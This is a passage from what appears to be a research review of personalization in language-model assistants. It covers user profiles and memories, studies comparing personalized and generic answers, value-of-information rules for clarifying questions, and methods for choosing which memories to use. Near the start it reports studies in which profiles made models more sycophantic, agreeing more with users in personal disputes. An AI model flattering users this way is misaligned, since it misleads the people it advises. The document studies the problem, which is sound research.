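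The people were fictional and the messages were written to provoke the effect, so the seven-point figure doesn't estimate how much profiles matter in ordinary use. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked several models for advice on personal disputes with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. Profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, which suggests that a profile needn't lead to flattery. The students also rated explanations of political topics, and here too a model's explanations reflected their views more only if the model had inferred those views correctly.

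### Do users come to harm?

More agreement in a model's answers doesn't prove that people are worse off. *Tailored to you* measured effects on people. For five days in a row, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a persona based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had no personal information.

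Participants noticed the personalization, but most of the effects people worry about didn't appear. Compared with the control group, they felt no closer to the chatbot, reported no deeper self-disclosure and had no more regrets about what they had shared. They also didn't find it more useful. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, so repeated use increased closeness with or without personalization.

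The study also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. At the end, participants had to propose unusual uses for a household item, and the chatbot offered them some impossible ideas. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on their ideas being plausible. Neither form of personalization significantly increased the number of impossible ideas they accepted. People whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its *plausible* ideas, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

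After the first session, however, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to personalize may have been the cause.

These are good reasons to doubt that profiles give chatbots strong influence over people, at least within a week. The study was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It tested whether users accept a chatbot's mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the results on sycophancy, which concern chatbots accepting users' mistakes. It also didn't measure the quality of the advice. After a pilot, the researchers instructed all the chatbots not to heighten the emotions in a conversation, which may have removed some of the flattery a commercial product would produce.

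### Is it paternalistic to override choices?

An assistant that gives people what it predicts will be good for them, instead of what they would choose, replaces their judgement with its designer's. Many people would object to this even if the designer were usually right, which may not be the case. A model of someone's welfare can also fail in all the ways that a model of their choices can, and there is usually far less data to check it against.

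*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such an intervention, gives this objection some support. It used a browser extension to re-rank what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Its five alternative rankings favoured posts that were constructive, informative or likely to appeal to both political sides. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is mostly a benefit to society rather than to the individual user. But users reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't improve.

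Overriding engagement doesn't always have that downside. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, another social network. One group's feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the 2024 US election, that group enjoyed the platform more than people whose feed maximized engagement.

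One reply is to judge benefit by the user's own standards. Kleinberg and colleagues count only what the user's reflective side values, and they don't conclude that a good host would ban chips. Another reply is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' answers to their survey. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but mostly because it removed tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility *towards* those opponents remained about as common. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per user, so a real feed might do better. Still, people may sincerely ask for something that makes them more one-sided.

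Balepur and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and warn of an "eat your veggies" effect if designers care only about helpfulness. They propose keeping the content that helps and adapting its presentation to the user's taste. That works well for their plans because the users already wanted to answer quickly and correctly, so the better plan serves their goal. It is harder when the goal is in doubt. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may not want to make up, and it is not an assistant's place to decide that they should.

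Declining to flatter that person isn't paternalistic in the same way. If the assistant tells them they may have been in the wrong, they can still decide not to apologize.

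## Do language-model assistants answer better with or without a user profile?

Language-model assistants don't consistently answer better with a user profile. People's votes suggest that their tastes differ enough for an accurate user model to help considerably. But in direct comparisons, people and automatic judges often haven't preferred the personalized answer to the generic one. Personalized answers sometimes lose because the profile is wrong and sometimes because the assistant uses a correct profile badly.

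### The possible gain

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates from 115,396 Arena votes to calculate how much a platform could gain by knowing its users' tastes. They collected answers to 4,916 prompts from ten models released in 2024 and 2025, and simulated 1,000 users whose tastes varied as much as the votes implied. For each prompt, the platform could look at all ten finished answers and show the user one. The default was to show Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer every time.

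If the platform knew only the prompt, it would pick the answer that best suited average tastes, which would beat the default 54% of the time, counting identical answers as half a win. If it also knew the user's tastes, its answer would beat the default 65% of the time. It would choose a different answer from the default for 71% of requests, and the user would prefer that answer 71% of the time.

A real platform would have to learn these tastes. In a further simulation, 200 users each voted on 40 pairs of answers, and the platform used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of each user's tastes. Ten votes closed 29% of the utility gap between having only the prompt and having the user's exact tastes. Forty votes closed 58% and raised the win rate to 60%.

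The potential gain from a user profile depends on how much users differ, which varies a lot between features. The table gives tastes as the change in log-odds of winning a vote from adding a link, an emoji or a table, or from one standard deviation more length or bold text. For links and bold text, we calculated the last column from the other two columns.

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Users whose taste is opposite to the average |
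|---|---|---|---|
| Links | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 41% |

Someone whose taste for links is one standard deviation above average would pick an answer with a link over an otherwise identical one 81% of the time, compared with 17% for someone one standard deviation below average. For length, the percentages are 67% and 52%, so even a user with an unusually weak taste for length slightly prefers the longer answer. An assistant therefore has more to gain from learning whether a user likes links than whether they like short answers. But links matter less overall than these percentages suggest, because only 4% of the answers in the data contained one. Users hardly seemed to differ in whether they liked a positive or negative tone.

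### Why this is close to a best case

The simulated platform almost perfectly meets the conditions of Good's theorem, because it is given the true distribution of tastes and users vote by exactly the rule in its model. Its user model is therefore correctly specified, and learning about users can't hurt them on average. A chatbot has no such guarantee, and it usually has to infer preferences from hints in conversation, which are weaker evidence than 40 deliberate choices between answers the user has read.

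The simulation also assumes that each user's tastes stay fixed, but someone may want a table when comparing phones and none when writing a letter of condolence. Arena can link only a few votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as separate. Their estimates of how much people differ may therefore include changes in one person's tastes from one vote to the next, which a user's history can't predict. If such changes made up half of the variance in taste for links, the standard deviation of lasting differences between users would be about 1.1 instead of 1.5.

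Choosing among finished answers also requires generating ten of them. Much of the benefit comes from having several drafts, since a platform that knew the user's tastes would get about two-thirds of the gain by choosing among ten drafts from Gemini alone. If the platform had to pick a model before any model wrote an answer, using the prompt and 40 earlier votes, it would win only 54% of the time.

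A cheaper method is to tell one model what the user likes. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as "use tables", and had Gemini 2.5 Pro follow them. They estimated that users would prefer the result to the default 68% of the time. Combining such instructions with a choice among several models' answers raised this to 77%, so personalization could achieve more than 65%. However, links provided 42% of the gain from the instructions, and the estimates count a link as valuable even if it doesn't work. If links were worth nothing, the 68% would fall to 61%.

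These instructions also allow a test of a wrong user model. When the researchers scored each answer by a different user's tastes, it was on average only 0.01 log-odds worse than an answer written without instructions. This small difference depends on the form of their model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's value at a constant rate, so a user who likes long answers never finds one too long. The same mistake does much more harm if users have an ideal length that an answer can overshoot, as in the squared-loss example. There, giving each user the ideal length of another user picked at random doubles the expected loss from 1 to 2.

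All of these win rates are predictions from the estimated preferences. Nobody voted on the personalized answers.

### Guessing from a question or two

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could find out what a new user wanted and then provide it. The study gave 21 models, the newest from 2025, questions from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. Each model answered under three conditions: seeing only the question, being able to talk to the user for up to five turns first, and having a full list of the user's preferences. Language models invented the 100 users, played them in conversation and graded how well each answer fitted their preferences, such as how much jargon or empathy they wanted.

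In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), answers written after talking to the user fitted the user's preferences worse than generic answers did. This happened with 11 of the 21 models on one logic test and with four on a test of social situations. Even the best combination closed only about 40% of the gap between generic answers and answers written with the full list.

The models asked only 1.42 questions on average (the paper also gives 1.48). Li and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of the answer that had been acceptable. This looks like the combination of faults described at the start, in which an assistant has little data and treats it as strong evidence. An assistant can learn little from one or two replies about which of some 20 possible preferences matter for a question, so one that allowed for its uncertainty would have stayed close to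 its generic answer.

The 29% is a share of combinations and doesn't mean that 29% of users got a worse answer. In most of the other combinations, personalizing helped on average. The grading is also uncertain, because three people who judged which preferences were relevant to a sample of the questions agreed only moderately. Invented users who volunteer nothing may also be harder to personalize for than real people, who often explain what they want.

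### Answers built on people's own memories

The most direct evidence comes from people judging answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people built profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. One of three recent models, picked at random, then answered each of their past questions twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none. Participants saw the two answers side by side, unlabeled, and said which they would rather receive. After unreliable responses were removed, 821 judgments remained.

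| | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Told to use them where relevant (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Told to use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary instruction, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary instruction, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
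| Ordinary instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

With the ordinary instruction, answers with memory and answers without it did about equally well. The difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. But memory helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 more often than it hurt them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with memory lost to those without it almost twice as often as they won.

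For each person, the researchers used a language model to pick, from 100 pairs of answers, the 15 in which memory had made the largest difference. These figures therefore mostly describe departures from the default rather than everyday use. Excluding ties, people preferred the departure to the default 48% of the time under the ordinary instruction, just below the 50% needed to break even if a good departure gains as much as a bad one loses.

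People's judgments were also noisy. Ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and chose the same side only 68% of the time. Noise pushes results towards an even split, so the real differences may be larger than those in the table.

Two of the examples show where memory might help. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The assistant without memory had to ask what "them" meant, while the assistant with memory inferred that the person meant a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night. The person slightly preferred the answer that used memory. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The assistant had a stored note that this person is most productive around noon, so it scheduled the main session from noon to two. The person much preferred the generic answer, which suggested late morning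 or early afternoon and added a rehearsal that evening and a final check the next morning.

In the first case, memory supplied a fact that the question had left out, but in the second it added little because the generic answer was already usable. The person gave no reason, so we don't know whether the note was wrong or whether they liked the fuller plan. Across the clear preferences in the study, the number of headings and the length best predicted which answer people chose. Relevant memories made people more likely to prefer the answer that used them, and unjustified assumptions about the person made people less likely to prefer it.

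### How the verdict depends on what the evaluator knows

Automatic judges chose differently from participants when comparing the same answers. In 291 comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, which was given the question, the memories and both answers, chose it 67.2% of the time. Skywork, an existing reward model, chose it 81.1% of the time with access to the memories and 19.6% without. Skywork predicted participants' choices poorly in both cases. It was right 52.9% of the time with the memories and 58.8% without them, while always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time.

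An evaluator that sees the profile may reward an answer just for using it, while one that doesn't may mark an answer down for departing from the default in a way that suits the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem. It used 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, all from conversations in which a user had shown dissatisfaction. Each request came with a profile of seven facts: the user's age group, region, schooling, stage of life and device type, how much they used AI, and how often they gave positive or negative feedback. Seven assistants from 2026 answered each request with and without the profile.

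The judge was a reward model trained on real users' preferences between two answers to the same request. It picked the generic answer in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile and 54.8% with it, although the answers were the same. With a scrambled profile, 57% of this 7.7-point drop disappeared, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all.

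An evaluation without the profile would therefore have exaggerated the harm from personalizing, but even the judge that saw the profile preferred the generic answer slightly more often. This judge's results on a separate test of 800 pairs are good reason to trust it more than Skywork. It agreed with real users' choices 81.9% of the time when it saw the profile and 76.9% when it didn't, while human annotators agreed with those choices 82.7% of the time. However, no users rated the answers in the main comparison.

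The average also combines very different results for different groups of users. The judge chose the personalized answer 62.8% of the time for users who gave plenty of feedback of both kinds and 61.3% of the time for those whose feedback was mostly critical, but less than 40% of the time for users who gave little or no feedback, who made up about two-thirds of the total. These differences may be partly an artefact, because the profile shown to the judge includes the user's feedback habits. The judge could be reacting to the description "critical" rather than to what those users want from an answer.

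Personalized answers did better at the start of a conversation than later on. The judge preferred them 50.2% of the time when there were no earlier messages and 41.2% when there were. The assistant may be able to learn most of what a profile this general offers from a few messages, which also concern what the user wants now.

### Errors that automatic scoring missed

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with complaints from users. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports for scientists. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor the report, and then writes it. The user can correct the profile and the proposals along the way. The tool runs mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

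The tool did well in automatic tests with invented users. For example, a language model judged that 97.1% of the statements in Gemini's profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. None of the automatic measures had covered the nine most common reasons for their complaints about the rest:

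| Stage | Complaint | Share of complaints at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses the wrong terms or details for the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something true of some papers to all the user's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a trait of the user | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Proposals | Would narrow the report too much | 43.8% |
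| Proposals | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Uses the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of what the user asked for | 22.8% |

The third complaint is a clear example of a wrong likelihood. One profile statement was that the user lists their contributions in their papers. That is true, but nearly every computer scientist does it, so it reveals almost nothing about this user. The statement will still pass a test that only checks it against the papers.

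The proposals and reports went wrong even though the tool was working from profiles that participants had approved. They had already deleted or corrected the bad statements, but the tool still proposed to narrow the report too much or take it off the subject. A similar problem had appeared in the tests with invented users, where, depending on the model, 16% to 28% of the personalized proposals conflicted with the question, compared with 7% to 11% of the generic ones.

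Balepur and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect these problems when asked. They gave four models the material the participants saw, along with a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked whether the participant would be satisfied. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Training a model on people's own judgments may work better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a simple model trained this way predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time for people it had no data on.

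The interviews don't show whether the profiles improved the reports overall, because the participants had no generic report to compare them with. All five students in a pilot preferred the personalized reports, but they liked the generic and personalized proposals about equally.

### How memories crowd out the question

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, studied what happens inside an assistant that overuses its memories. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. Many of the questions have nothing to do with the user. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Other questions invite flattery, or cover related topics to test for repetitive answers. Six models, all from 2024 and 2025, answered with and without memory systems. A language model scored just under half of the answers. The researchers scored the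 rest, which tested for repetition, by how similar the answers were to one another.

Memory lowered the overall score in every case, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The researchers chose questions where memory could add little, so these figures don't measure how often it does harm in ordinary use. They are more useful for understanding how memory causes harm.

The problem starts at retrieval, where the memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant, leaving the model to filter them out. Returning only memories that closely resemble the question wouldn't fully solve this, because irrelevant memories can resemble it too. For questions that touched on a user's interests without being about the user, the memories one system retrieved had an average similarity to the question of around 80%.

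The model then gives the memories too much weight. Language models give some parts of their input more attention than others, and the memories got more than twice as much as the question, adjusted for length. Attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer. But the answers also mentioned the user's interests where these didn't belong and became more alike across different questions, as we would expect if the memories had too much influence.

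A memory system can recall facts about the user better and still make this problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS answered 77.9% of questions about the user's past correctly, compared with 48.7% for simple retrieval, so it would do better on a benchmark that tests only recall. But it lowered the overuse score, where lower is worse, by 49.6%, compared with 32.7% for simple retrieval.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of profiles and retrieved memories by testing 13 models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.4, with a profile, with memories, with both and with neither. A language model judged most of the results. The profile was the main cause of irrelevant personal references. On a scale where 100 means none, adding a profile lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 100 to 12, but GPT-5.4-mini's only to 97. Profiles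 also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard test questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking.

Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users. They pooled all the suggestions the models made, about 20 per request, and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. Averaged over the 13 models, answers included 81% of the useful suggestions when written without personal information, 55% with retrieved memories and 43% with a profile. Which suggestions the models left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health.

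A generic answer that lists many options works for a wide range of users because each can pick what suits them. A tailored answer makes part of that choice for the user, so if the user model is wrong, the answer may leave out the best option. A missing option is also harder for the user to notice than an irrelevant remark about their hobbies. When the researchers told models with both a profile and memories to consider first whether the information was necessary, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 16 to 91, but its share of useful suggestions rose only from 31% to 39%.

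A user may prefer three good suggestions to fifteen, but the measure counts every useful suggestion left out as a loss. Wang and colleagues accept that a change in behaviour need not be harmful, and people's ratings of the answers' usefulness did not fall in proportion to the measured changes.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, also found that written profiles have more effect than retrieved memories, but in their test the profiles helped. They had people choose which of two answers was more helpful and better suited to a described user, then checked whether models from 2024 and 2025 made the same choice in 8,298 cases. The models did considerably better with a written profile, but no better with retrieved memories than with no information about the user. This shows that models can recognize a well-personalized answer when they have a clear profile, but not that users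 would prefer such an answer to a generic one.

### A correct profile, badly used

If a profile is wrong, the designer needs better data or a better way to interpret it. If the profile is correct but still makes answers worse, making it more accurate won't help much. A designer can tell these cases apart by comparing answers written with no profile, with the user's own profile and with somebody else's. If answers written with the user's own profile are better than those written with somebody else's but worse than those written with none, the profile contains useful information that the assistant is misusing. If they are no better than those written with somebody else's, the profile may be wrong or too general to matter.

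Several of the studies include part of this comparison. In one condition, *PrefDisco* gave models the full list of a user's preferences, which contained no errors because the researchers had written it themselves. Accuracy still fell, from 65.2% without the list to 61.8% with it. It was 60.1% when the models had to find out the preferences by asking, so about two-thirds of the total loss occurred even with a perfect user model. The loss was largest on a set of competition mathematics problems, while accuracy improved on a test of common sense.

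Li and colleagues think that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of solution methods, which work less well when the user wants a different kind of explanation. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, since a person who asks for a solution without calculus may have ruled out the easiest method. But few users would knowingly accept a wrong answer to get an explanation that suits them better.

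Hong and colleagues' results suggest a simpler way of misusing profiles. All seven assistants had the same profiles, but only GPT-5.5 did better with them for every group of users, with the judge preferring its personalized answers between 57% and 72% of the time. GPT-5.5 ranked sixth of the seven overall, but it was the only one that didn't generally write shorter answers when it had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the worse it did with a profile (a correlation of 0.96). Seven assistants are too few to prove that the shortening caused this. But the profiles contained nothing about preferred length, so most of the assistants were making the mistake described in the opening, giving shorter answers without good evidence that the user wanted them.

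## When should an assistant ask, or fall back on the default?

An assistant should ask when the answer is likely to improve its choice enough to justify the burden on the user. If the burden would be too great, and there is no evidence that departing from the default based on this kind of data improves choices, it should give the default. But an assistant with a bad user model will also misjudge how much a question would help.

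Suppose an assistant has a stored note that a user prefers short answers, and the user asks how a heat pump works. The assistant can follow the note and write two sentences. It can partly follow the note, by putting a short summary above the full explanation or by giving the note less weight, as in tempering. It can ask how long an answer the user wants, or it can ignore the note and write its usual page.

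### The rule for asking

Let y be the user's answer to a question and c the question's cost, in the same units as the payoff. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the assistant ask if

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\max_a E_q[u(a,\theta)\mid y] \;-\; \max_a E_q[u(a,\theta)] \;>\; c$$

The first term is the payoff the assistant expects after hearing the answer, and the second is the payoff it expects from acting now. A question has no value if the answer can't change the assistant's choice, however uncertain the assistant is. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of planning a candy blend. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it has no value, whereas the price of maltose does change the blend.

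The rule also accounts for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested it on games where a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold treats the two alike, although the same level of doubt may well justify a question about a disease but not about an animal. Across these games and two other tasks, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

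Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a language model do the whole calculation. The model lists what the user might mean, weighs the possibilities, simulates the user's answers and scores what it could do after each. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had preferences such as non-dairy milk, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 points, but only when the model was shown other users' preferences, which served as a rough population prior. Without them, it only matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked a small fraction as many questions.

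### How a wrong user model misjudges a question

The rule uses the assistant's own probabilities. In the brief-or-detailed example, the user model gives a 75% chance that someone who writes a short message wants a brief answer, but the real figure is 46%. Suppose the assistant can ask "Brief or detailed?", asking reduces the payoff by 0.3, and users always answer truthfully. Before subtracting the 0.3, the assistant expects a payoff of 1 if it asks, compared with 0.75 if it doesn't. The expected gain of 0.25 is less than 0.3, so it doesn't ask. The brief answer it then writes satisfies only 46% of these users, so asking would have gained 0.54 before the same subtraction.

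The gap can be much larger for answer length. Under squared loss, learning the user's exact ideal length removes all of the expected loss, so the value of asking equals that loss. In the single-signal example, the assistant expects the loss to be 0.20, but it is actually 1.32, so the assistant undervalues the question by a factor of more than six.

An assistant can also overvalue a question if it will misread the reply. Suppose it asks "Are you in a hurry?" and a yes misleads it as much as a short message does. It then expects to gain 0.24 but loses 0.06, and it also wastes the user's time. Asking directly about the preference is safer because the reply leaves less to misinterpret.

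The assistant also won't ask about anything its model leaves out. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that a Bayesian model's uncertainty doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong, and that a system choosing its own questions can get stuck on similar ones. An assistant that stores preferred length as a single number might keep refining that number and never ask whether it depends on the occasion. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) partly addresses this by replacing the likelihood with a loss function when choosing what to measure. This method tends to do better than the standard one when the model is wrong and can do about as well when the model is right.

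Even with a correct model, the rule can miss useful questions because it evaluates them one at a time. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also uses this common simplification. One of Tang and colleagues' tasks is to plan door-to-door rides for two vehicles from records that omit, among other facts, a 25-minute limit on each ride. Learning the limit makes no difference to a planner who knows only the records. But once the planner knows the other missing facts, even the safest plan made without knowing the limit can fall 14% short of the best one.

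### Relying on corrections

If users can easily correct a wrong answer, acting may be better than asking. Suppose a correction reduces the value to the user by 0.4 and always leads to the right answer. In the brief-or-detailed example, the assistant that wrongly starts with a brief answer now averages 0.78, compared with 0.70 for asking first. Starting with the default would average 0.82, so the wrong user model still does harm, but less than before. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count possible corrections when calculating the value of acting, and their assistant asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct it.

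Real users may be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knows the missing facts, over 79 sessions. After an incorrect plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An assistant that learns to rely on corrections from simulated users will therefore get fewer from real users, who also can't correct an omission they haven't noticed.

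### Do models ask about what matters?

Tang and colleagues tested four recent models on 43 planning tasks in areas such as delivery routes and staff schedules. In each task, a simulated person, calibrated on the human sessions, knew several facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In the ride-planning task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which didn't.

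The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test was harder than ordinary conversation in one respect, because the simulated person answered only questions about specific objects, while a real dispatcher might well answer "Is there anything else I should know?" Still, the results suggest that asking too few questions, 1.42 per conversation in PrefDisco, wasn't the only problem, and that choosing better questions would help more than increasing their number.

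### Acting on a doubtful preference

An assistant may have good evidence of a user's preference, but the preference may later become doubtful. For example, a user who has told the assistant that she prefers savoury dishes might start talking about the bakeries she is trying in her area, which raises a doubt, and then admit to a new taste for sweet things. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred at such points. They then examined the replies that eight models wrote.

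| Main approach of the reply | Preference well established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| *Models' replies that mainly act on the stored preference* | *83%* | *59%* | *52%* |

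People rarely wanted an assistant to ask when their preference was well established. When it was uncertain, they liked being offered options about as much as being asked a question, which is a good argument for using part of the user model. The assistants mostly kept acting on the stored preference.

The gap between 59% and 8.5% probably overstates the problem. The 59% counts each reply by its main approach, and many of those replies also included a question or an alternative. Language models wrote the dialogues, and the people judging them weren't the users whose preferences were in doubt. But the models often failed to write a suitable reply even though they could usually recognize one. When the preference was uncertain, they picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but wrote one only 37% of the time. When the researchers specified the approach,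 the models followed it in 95% of replies, so they had trouble choosing an approach rather than carrying it out.

Prompting didn't solve this. Instructions and examples mostly made the models more cautious everywhere, even where the preference was well established. Training worked better. In four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for when the model's internal choice of approach matched people's preferences raised it to 65.5%.

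### Is this memory relevant?

Even a well-established preference can be irrelevant to a request. For example, a user's love of strong rhythms doesn't help when they want music to fall asleep to. In Feng and colleagues' RPEval benchmark, an assistant must decide whether to ignore a memory, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore the memory, people did so 86% of the time. Four models from 2024 and 2025 did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even when instructed to judge whether each memory applied. GPT-5 chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1.

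One remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model list several possible intentions behind a request, some that involve the memory and some that don't, and generate the request a user with each intention would have written. The model ranks the intentions by how close the generated request is to the real one, and separately by how plausible they are given the user's history. It then picks the intention with the best combined rank. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would probably not have asked for "something to fall asleep to", so the method ignores that preference.

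When several memories were present, RP-Reasoner reduced the severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative. The share of cases in which it handled every memory correctly rose from 7% to 24%, which is still low. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant. However, on the same test, a model without the method was scored as handling every memory correctly in 48% of cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner. Because the test contains only failures, it also can't measure how many good answers the method would spoil.

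RP-Reasoner relies on its own model of how users phrase requests, and that model could also be wrong. For example, users may leave a preference out of a request because they expect the assistant to remember it.

### Adding one record at a time

Instead of judging whether each memory is relevant, an assistant can estimate whether adding it would improve the answer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, do this with a method called ENOUGH, which builds a new profile for every request from records of what the user did before, such as the product reviews they wrote and the ratings they gave:

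1. A search tool finds up to 20 past records related to the request. The profile starts empty.
2. A small model, the controller, scores each remaining record and the option to stop. The score rewards a better answer and information specific to this user, and subtracts a cost for the length of the prompt. It looks ahead to what later records could add.
3. The controller adds the record with the highest score, or stops if no record scores higher than stopping.
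4. It repeats this until it stops or has ten records. The language model then writes one answer using the finished profile, which may be empty.

To train the controller, Liu and colleagues tried many partial profiles and measured how much more or less probable each made the user's real response than an empty profile did. They also swapped in similar records from other users, because a good headline can help a model write headlines even if another user wrote it.

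They measured the need for such a method by giving the model a fixed number of records and comparing the output with that from an empty profile:

| Records in the profile | Average quality | Cases worse than with an empty profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | – |
| 1 | 97.6 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 31.7% |

Using ten records made nearly a third of cases worse, but average quality was still higher than with no records. The harm rate therefore doesn't justify abandoning profiles here, but it is a good reason not to add records just because they are available.

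ENOUGH beat all eight rival methods on each of six tasks, by modest margins. For example, it correctly identified which of two papers a researcher had cited 68.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the best rival. Its profiles averaged 510 tokens (word fragments), versus 905 for one of the strongest rivals. Its decisions about when to stop adding records were useful but imperfect. When the researchers forced it to add one more record, the output improved in 18.0% of cases and got worse in 16.9%. With three more records, it improved in 9.9% and got worse in 35.9%.

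When Liu and colleagues replaced the user's records with matched records from other people, more than half of the gain in the probability of the user's real response remained, so much of the benefit didn't depend on information specific to the user. The tasks also reward imitating what the user did before, which suits someone who wants a headline in their own style but not necessarily someone who wants an explanation.

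### Guarantees against a baseline

ENOUGH can return an empty profile, but it doesn't guarantee results at least as good as the default's. Some reinforcement learning methods offer this kind of guarantee.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start with records of how an existing policy, the baseline, performed. Their rule is to copy the baseline wherever there are too few records and otherwise choose whatever the records suggest is best. If N(x, a) is the number of times the records show action a in situation x, the new policy π satisfies

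$$\pi(a\mid x) = \pi_b(a\mid x) \quad \text{whenever } N(x,a) < N_{\min}$$

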